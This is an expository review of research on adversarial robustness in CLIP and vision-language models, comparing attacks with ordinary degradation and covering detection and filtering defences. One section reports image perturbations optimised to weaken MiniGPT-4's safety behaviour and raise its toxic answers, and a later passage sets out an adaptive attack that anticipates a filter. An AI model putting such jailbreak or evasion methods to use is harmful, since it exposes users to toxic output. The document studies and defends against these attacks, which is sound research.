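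### Attacks that do not transfer between detectors

CLIP-based and convolutional detectors of AI-generated images both fail under attacks computed with their own gradients, but perturbations made for one type of detector do not easily fool the other. This is hard to explain if the attacks work by lowering overall image quality.

Suppose that each perturbation has a single severity and that more severe damage always does more harm. Then whichever of two perturbations harms the convolutional detector more should also harm the CLIP-based detector more, even if the detectors differ in sensitivity. Poor transfer in both directions contradicts this, because the perturbation made for each detector harms that detector more than the other perturbation does.

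But image quality may not have a single scale, since a detector can tolerate one kind of damage and fail under another. Perturbations made for the two families also divide their strength differently between fine and coarse patterns. Each set might therefore damage a quality cue that only one family uses.

Flipping the perturbation would help separate these explanations because it keeps the balance between fine and coarse patterns. If the flipped perturbation still fooled the detector it was made for, a quality cue would be a good explanation. If it mostly failed, as in the tests by Elsayed and colleagues, its exact fit to the image would matter more.

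Good transfer to other models would not have been evidence for general degradation either. Elsayed and colleagues used ten networks to make perturbations that often fooled two others, but these perturbations had almost no effect when flipped.

### Noise and the safety of vision-language models

Ordinary noise may account for part of an attack's effect on some vision-language models. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such models gave toxic answers to 1,200 challenging text prompts, each paired with an image. It compared results for a clean image, noisy versions of it, and versions optimised to weaken the model's safety behaviour.

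With the clean image, MiniGPT-4, which uses a CLIP-type image encoder, gave toxic answers to 34.8 per cent of the prompts. The table compares each attack with noise of roughly similar strength. The last column gives the noise's increase over the clean image as a share of the attack's increase.

| Attack limit, in steps | Toxic answers under attack | Standard deviation of noise, in steps | Toxic answers with noise | Share |
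|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 53.6% | 15 | 38.5% | 20% |
| 32 | 59.4% | 30 | 44.1% | 38% |
| 64 | 67.2% | 75 | 44.1% | 29% |

By this measure, noise alone can explain a fifth to two fifths of the increase. Even stronger noise cannot explain the rest, because its effect levelled off. The highest rate at any noise strength was 46.3 per cent, well below the rate under the weakest attack.

Noise affected other models differently. For LLaVA-v1.5, which uses CLIP's original ViT-L/14 encoder, moderate noise raised the rate only from 57.7 to 60.1 per cent. This 2.4-point rise is weak evidence that noise affects LLaVA's safety behaviour, because MiniGPT-4's rate with the clean image varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.6 points.

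The researchers also used a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add a little noise to the attacked images and then try to remove it. MiniGPT-4's rate fell to about 45 per cent for all three attacks, close to the 44.1 per cent for plain noise. This could mean the treatment removed the aimed part of the perturbation and left ordinary noise behind. But it can also leave noise of its own, so the remaining effect may not have come from the attack.

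Training with noisy images and examples of safe answers largely removed MiniGPT-4's weakness to noise. The retrained model gave toxic answers to 16.0 per cent of the prompts with the clean image and 16.5 per cent with a noisy one. Under an attack with a limit of 32 steps, the rate was still 53.7 per cent. The attack therefore raised the rate by 37.7 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for noise.

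## How weakness to attacks relates to weakness to degradation

Changing each colour value by one step ruins CLIP's accuracy when an attacker chooses the changes, while random noise several times as large barely lowers it. A single weakness could produce both results, because an attacker searches for the nearest image that CLIP gets wrong and random noise hardly ever reaches it. The results therefore don't show that CLIP's weaknesses to attacks and to poor images are unrelated.

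### One boundary, two kinds of error

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, make this argument with geometry. They treat an image as a point with one coordinate for each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that the boundary between right and wrong labels is flat near the image and lies at a distance $d$. Gaussian noise adds an independent random amount with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single normal variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many coordinates the image has. The noise causes an error when this part exceeds $d$, so the error rate $p$ fixes the distance:

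$$p = 1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ reverses it.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so noise with a sigma of 0.1 typically has a length of $0.1\times\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 39. If this noise causes errors 1 per cent of the time, the nearest error is $0.1\times\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$, or about 0.23, away. A model can therefore classify an image correctly after 99 out of 100 random changes of length 39 and still get it wrong after a particular change about 170 times smaller. Spread evenly over the image, that smaller change alters each colour value by about 0.15 of a step on the 0 to 255 scale, while the noise has a sigma of 25.5 steps.

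The formula also shows that a noise control reveals little about the cause of a weakness. The noise that Xing and colleagues added to clean images, up to 4 steps per value, has a standard deviation of about 0.009. If a flat boundary lay about 0.02 from the image, this noise would cause errors 1 per cent of the time, and at twice that distance it would almost never cause them. An attack limited to 1 step per value can move the image by up to 1.5. A model with an ordinary flat boundary between about 0.04 and 1.5 away could therefore pass the noise control and fail under the attack.

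Passing a noise control therefore shows that the direction of the change matters, but not that the weakness to attacks is separate from the weakness to noise. The same is true of a control that uses flipped perturbations, because a flipped perturbation also no longer points toward the decision boundary.

### How well real networks fit

For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level at which a network misclassified 1 per cent of noisy copies, then used gradients to search for the closest misclassified image. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance to that image was usually close to what the formula predicts from the noise level. Given the networks' error rates on noisy images, we should therefore expect attacks to succeed with tiny changes.

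The formula is only roughly accurate for individual pictures. Noise with a sigma of 0.08 caused one ImageNet photograph to be labelled "miniature poodle" 0.1 per cent of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189. But another attack produced the label "indri" at a distance of only 0.024. If the boundary that close were flat, 38 per cent of the noisy copies would be labelled "indri". Unless noise did produce that label very often, the boundary must bend towards the picture in that direction.

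The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality covers curved boundaries. Among error regions that Gaussian noise hits with the same probability $p$ below one half, one with a flat boundary leaves noisy images furthest from an error. So for any network, at least half of all noisy copies have an error within $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-p)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. This result applies to images that already contain noise. For clean images, the argument rests on measurements by Ford and colleagues, which did not include CLIP.

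If the two weaknesses share a cause, training against one should help with the other, and it partly did. Networks trained on noisy images became harder to attack, and adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, improved accuracy under noise and blur. Training on noise also raised an ImageNet network's accuracy under JPEG compression from 56.2 to 63.6 per cent, but lowered it in fog from 60.0 to 54.0 per cent and under reduced contrast from 45.2 to 39.0 per cent. Adversarial training lowered accuracy even more in the hardest contrast test on CIFAR-10, from about 85 to 55 per cent. The shared cause, if there is one, therefore explains weakness to noise and some loss of fine detail, but not to every kind of degradation.

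The noise-trained network correctly classified 57 per cent of images with the heaviest Gaussian noise when the researchers added the noise in memory, but only 10 per cent when they used the published ImageNet-C files, which are JPEGs. People can hardly see the difference, and the compression was not designed to fool the network. Any noise score from the published files, for CLIP or another model, therefore measures the effects of noise and compression together.

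### Errors away from the training data

According to a related account, networks make most of their strange mistakes on images unlike any they trained on. Photographs are a poor test of this, because nobody can say exactly which altered photographs still count as normal. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, instead trained a network on 66 million computer-drawn curves to recognise whether a curve crosses itself. The drawing program defines exactly which images are possible, and software computes the correct label for each.

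The network got 98.75 per cent of new curves right. Its ordinary mistakes were mostly on hard curves, where a tiny change would have changed the correct answer. A pixel attack of length 0.15, which is very hard to see, lowered accuracy to 12.86 per cent and worked on easy curves as well as hard ones. The researchers then restricted the attack to changing the curve's shape, so that every attacked image was one the program could have drawn. The most harmful of these attacks lowered accuracy only to 94.8 per cent.

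Training with noise had almost the same effect as that restriction. After training on curves with noise of sigma 0.08, the network got 92.84 per cent right under the original pixel attack. The noise was typically 4.8 long, 32 times the length of the attack, so it seldom resembled the attack. Ford and colleagues' formula helps to explain why the training still worked. With this much noise, a flat boundary 0.15 away would cause errors on about 3 per cent of images, so a network that learns to make fewer errors has to move the boundary further away.

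On this account, noise and attacks both produce images unlike those covered in training, and an attack does so with the smallest change. This may apply to CLIP, but the experiment can't establish that, because the curves were simple and the training set was about 55 times the size of ImageNet. Noise training also gave less protection at higher resolution. With twice as many pixels in each direction and the same amount of change per pixel, accuracy under attack was 88.5 per cent. Kindermans and Staats note that noise training protected their network far better than it had protected the photograph classifiers of Ford and colleagues.

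### Training CLIP against attacks

Developers have also trained CLIP's image encoder against attacks, and the resulting robustness to attacks does not match robustness to degradation. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) gave the chat system LLaVA several image encoders and had it write captions. Two of them, FARE and Sim-CLIP, are versions of CLIP briefly fine-tuned on attacked ImageNet pictures. A third was adversarially trained on a far larger collection of web images, then on ImageNet.

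A higher captioning score means that a caption agrees better with captions people wrote. Under an attack limited to 4 steps, plain CLIP's score fell from 126 to 4, FARE's from 117 to 35, and the large-scale encoder's from 110 to 77. The next table shows the percentage of its score that each system lost between the mildest and the strongest of five severities of ordinary corruption.

| Corruption | Plain CLIP | FARE | Sim-CLIP | Large-scale encoder |
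|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 10.7 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 2.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 33.9 | 55.7 | 49.1 | 27.9 |
| Glass blur | 58.9 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 48.6 |
| Defocus blur | 26.6 | 61.4 | 59.7 | 45.9 |
| Fog | 14.5 | 84.3 | 82.0 | 56.7 |
| Reduced contrast | 31.2 | 94.0 | 95.7 | 95.7 |

FARE lost more than half its score on 11 of the 15 corruptions, while plain CLIP did so on only one. Plain CLIP therefore coped best with most kinds of ordinary damage despite having almost no resistance to attacks, which is the main evidence that the two weaknesses have separate causes.

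JPEG compression is an exception, since the scores of all three attack-trained encoders fell less than plain CLIP's. Plain CLIP still scored highest under every corruption, including JPEG. The figures exclude whatever each system had already lost at the mildest severity.

The large-scale encoder fits the account of Ford and colleagues better than FARE and Sim-CLIP do. It lost less than plain CLIP under Gaussian noise and JPEG compression but much more under fog and reduced contrast, and Ford and colleagues' small networks showed a similar split. The comparison isn't clean, because this encoder has about three times as many parameters as CLIP's and the researchers trained LLaVA to work with it. For FARE and Sim-CLIP, training against attacks made performance worse under noise as well.

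Malik and colleagues suspect that the brief fine-tuning damaged CLIP's general abilities, and two other studies support them. In *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), FARE's average accuracy on 16 collections of unaltered images was 50.1 per cent, compared with 63.6 for plain CLIP. On satellite pictures it was 12.6 per cent, close to guessing among ten classes, compared with 42.9 for plain CLIP. An attack limited to 1 step then lowered FARE's average accuracy by barely another percentage point. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues, 2026) reports that attack-trained versions of CLIP did worse than plain CLIP on ImageNet-A, the collection of hard but unaltered photographs, and on pictures of objects with misleading words attached. This kind of general damage can easily make an encoder fail in fog as well.

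Resisting attacks does not have to cause this loss. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, tested an encoder the size of CLIP's ViT-L/14 that was trained from the start on attacked images, using web-scale image-text pairs. It scored 120 on clean pictures, compared with 121 for plain CLIP and 109 for FARE. Under their strongest attack, limited to 8 steps, it scored 53, compared with 2 for plain CLIP and 18 for FARE. FARE's narrow fine-tuning may therefore cause much of its trouble with corruption. If so, FARE is poor evidence about whether the two weaknesses share a cause in CLIP itself.

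CLIP's larger transformers generally cope better with degraded images, but this advantage disappears under the 1-step attack in Nie and colleagues' study. Average accuracy falls from 60.5 to 3.3 per cent for ViT-B/32 and from 69.8 to 1.7 per cent for ViT-L/14.

But the flat-boundary account predicts this too. A flat boundary could withstand an attack that moves an image by 1.5 only if it were so far away that noise with a sigma of 0.65 caused only 1 per cent errors, and noise that strong would obscure the picture. The attack is too strong to reveal a difference between the encoders. A better test would find the smallest change that fools each one.

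### Filtering an attacked image

Degrading an attacked image can help show whether the attack works by destroying detail. If it does, removing more detail should not raise CLIP's accuracy.

Nie and colleagues compared their defence with a simple low-pass filter, which, like a blur, keeps smooth patterns and weakens fine ones. The table gives average zero-shot accuracy, in per cent, over 16 collections, with an attack limited to 1 step.

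| Encoder | Clean | Clean, filtered | Attacked | Attacked, then filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.5 | 56.5 | 3.3 | 24.7 |
| ViT-B/16 | 63.6 | 56.7 | about 1 | 34.5 |
| ViT-L/14 | 69.8 | 67.9 | 1.7 | 48.0 |

The filter lowered accuracy on clean images but greatly raised it on attacked ones. For ViT-L/14, it recovered about two thirds of the accuracy lost to the attack. On the six collections of everyday objects, it raised this encoder's accuracy on attacked images from 4.0 to 66.9 per cent, while accuracy on clean images stayed at about 84 per cent. Recovery was weaker for fine distinctions, reaching only 33.9 per cent on car models, where the filter also lowered accuracy on clean images by 11.5 points.

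This is very hard to reconcile with general degradation. Blurring also removes ordinary noise, so the filter's benefit alone doesn't rule out that the attack does its harm as plain graininess, but graininess of this size does hardly any harm. Nie and colleagues compared how far an image's embedding moved under increasingly strong filtering. Images with Gaussian noise of up to 4 steps behaved almost exactly like clean ones, while the embeddings of attacked images moved abruptly, even when the attack was limited to 1 step.

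The difference is large enough to identify attacked images. Nie and colleagues compute the cosine similarity between the embeddings of an image and its filtered copy, and suspect an attack when the similarity is below 0.85. This measure separated clean from attacked images with an AUC above 0.95 on all the collections they report.

Their full defence then adjusts each suspicious image in three small steps. It looks for a change $\delta$ of at most 4 steps per colour value that raises

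$$\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x_{\text{low}})\big)-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the suspicious image and $x_{\text{low}}$ its filtered copy. This pulls the embedding towards the filtered copy's and away from its current position. For ViT-B/16, average accuracy under the 1-step attack reached 58.1 per cent, against 34.5 with the filter alone.

After some of these repairs, CLIP is more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. On Country211, where CLIP has to name the country in which a photograph was taken, ViT-B/16 gets 17.0 per cent of clean images right and 22.9 per cent of images that have been attacked and then repaired. The attacker used the correct answer to compute the perturbation, so a repair that pushes against the perturbation can draw on information about that answer. Recovered accuracy may therefore overstate how much of the original picture survived, and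 the same doubt applies to the second perturbation that Xing and colleagues used. The plain filter is less prone to this problem because it weakens the perturbation instead of reversing it. With ViT-L/14, accuracy with the filter was never higher on attacked images than on clean ones.

The filter works because most attacks on CLIP use fine patterns. Nie and colleagues found that about 90 per cent of the attack gradient's energy lies in medium and fine detail for all four CLIP encoders they measured. They also found that an attack confined to smooth patterns needed a limit of 16 steps to do as much harm as a fine-grained attack with a limit of 2.

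An attack can still put its signal in colour rather than fine detail. One that smoothly changes the colours of the whole picture lowered CLIP's ImageNet accuracy from 63.9 to 2.2 per cent, and the full defence raised it only to 3.7 per cent. Removing colour may work where removing detail fails. *FoCLIP* (2025) examined images optimised to match a caption better than they should. Converting them to greyscale lowered their CLIP scores by 63.2 per cent, compared with 8.5 per cent for ordinary images. General degradation wouldn't explain this gap, but a trace in the colours or a perturbation fitted to the model would.

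### Extra noise and false stability

Random noise has a stranger effect on attacked images than filtering does. Xing and colleagues measured how far noise $n$ moves an image's embedding, relative to the embedding's length:

$$\tau = \frac{\lVert f(x+n)-f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

When the noise was at most 1 or 4 steps, the embeddings of attacked images moved less than those of clean images, and they moved more only under stronger noise. Xing and colleagues call this false stability and interpret it as the attack trapping the embedding in a region that small random changes can't get it out of. They mention earlier work that found attacked images more sensitive to small noise, and attribute their own result to attacks that take many small steps.

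False stability is a problem for the simplest version of the flat-boundary account. If the encoder responded to small changes in the same way everywhere, as a linear function does, noise would move the embeddings of clean and attacked images by equal distances. The distances differ, so the encoder's response must change between the two images. Weakness to attacks and weakness to degradation could still share a cause, since the boundary between two labels can be nearly flat even if the encoder is not linear, but the formula somewhat oversimplifies the geometry.

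The link between false stability and general degradation is less clear. Embeddings of corrupted images tend to cluster together, so the embedding of a badly degraded image might also move little when more noise is added. A matched control would measure $\tau$ for images that already contain random noise as large as the attack. If their embeddings moved as much as those of clean images, ordinary degradation could not explain the stability.

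Using LLaVA, Malik and colleagues (2026) found that noise moved the features of attacked images more than those of clean ones. This need not contradict Xing and colleagues, who saw the same thing once the noise was strong enough. Although adding noise made the attacked images look worse, it brought the encoder's output closer to its output for the clean originals, with average cosine similarity rising from 0.53 to 0.71 as the noise increased. LLaVA's captions and answers also improved, from almost useless to about the level of systems with attack-trained encoders.

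### Attacks that expect the treatment

All these recoveries might shrink if the attacker knew what was coming. An attacker who expects a filter $G$ can include it in the optimisation and look for the perturbation that does the most harm *after* filtering:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(f(G(x+\delta)),\,t\big) \quad\text{with}\quad \max_i|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $L$ is the classification loss and $t$ is the text embedding for the correct class. The gradient now passes through the filter, so the search no longer uses up the allowed change on fine patterns that the filter would remove. Nie and colleagues did not try this attack against the filter. Their test with smooth patterns suggests that it would work but would need larger, more visible changes.

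Malik and colleagues tried something similar in 2026. They averaged the attack's loss over many noisy copies of the image, so that the perturbation would work despite the noise. Adding noise still helped LLaVA a good deal against this attack, but they say the protection does not extend to an attacker with full knowledge of the defence who fully adapts to it. Input filters also have a poor record. Ford and colleagues examined several published defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, that later attacks had already defeated. None made the classifiers better at handling Gaussian noise.

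If a filter restores accuracy after an attack, that attack did not work by destroying information. This is true even if the filter is a poor defence because more sophisticated attacks can get past it. But an attack that still works after filtering may be just as precisely targeted as one that doesn't, so its success is no evidence that it works like ordinary degradation.

An attack's survival under image degradation is even harder to interpret when the target is a detector of AI-generated images. The attacks in the RAID benchmark often still fooled CLIP-based detectors after JPEG compression, but compression alone can make these detectors more likely to classify fakes as real, so it may account for some of the missed fakes. To separate the two effects, an experimenter would have to compress the same fakes without attacking them and count how many the detector misses.
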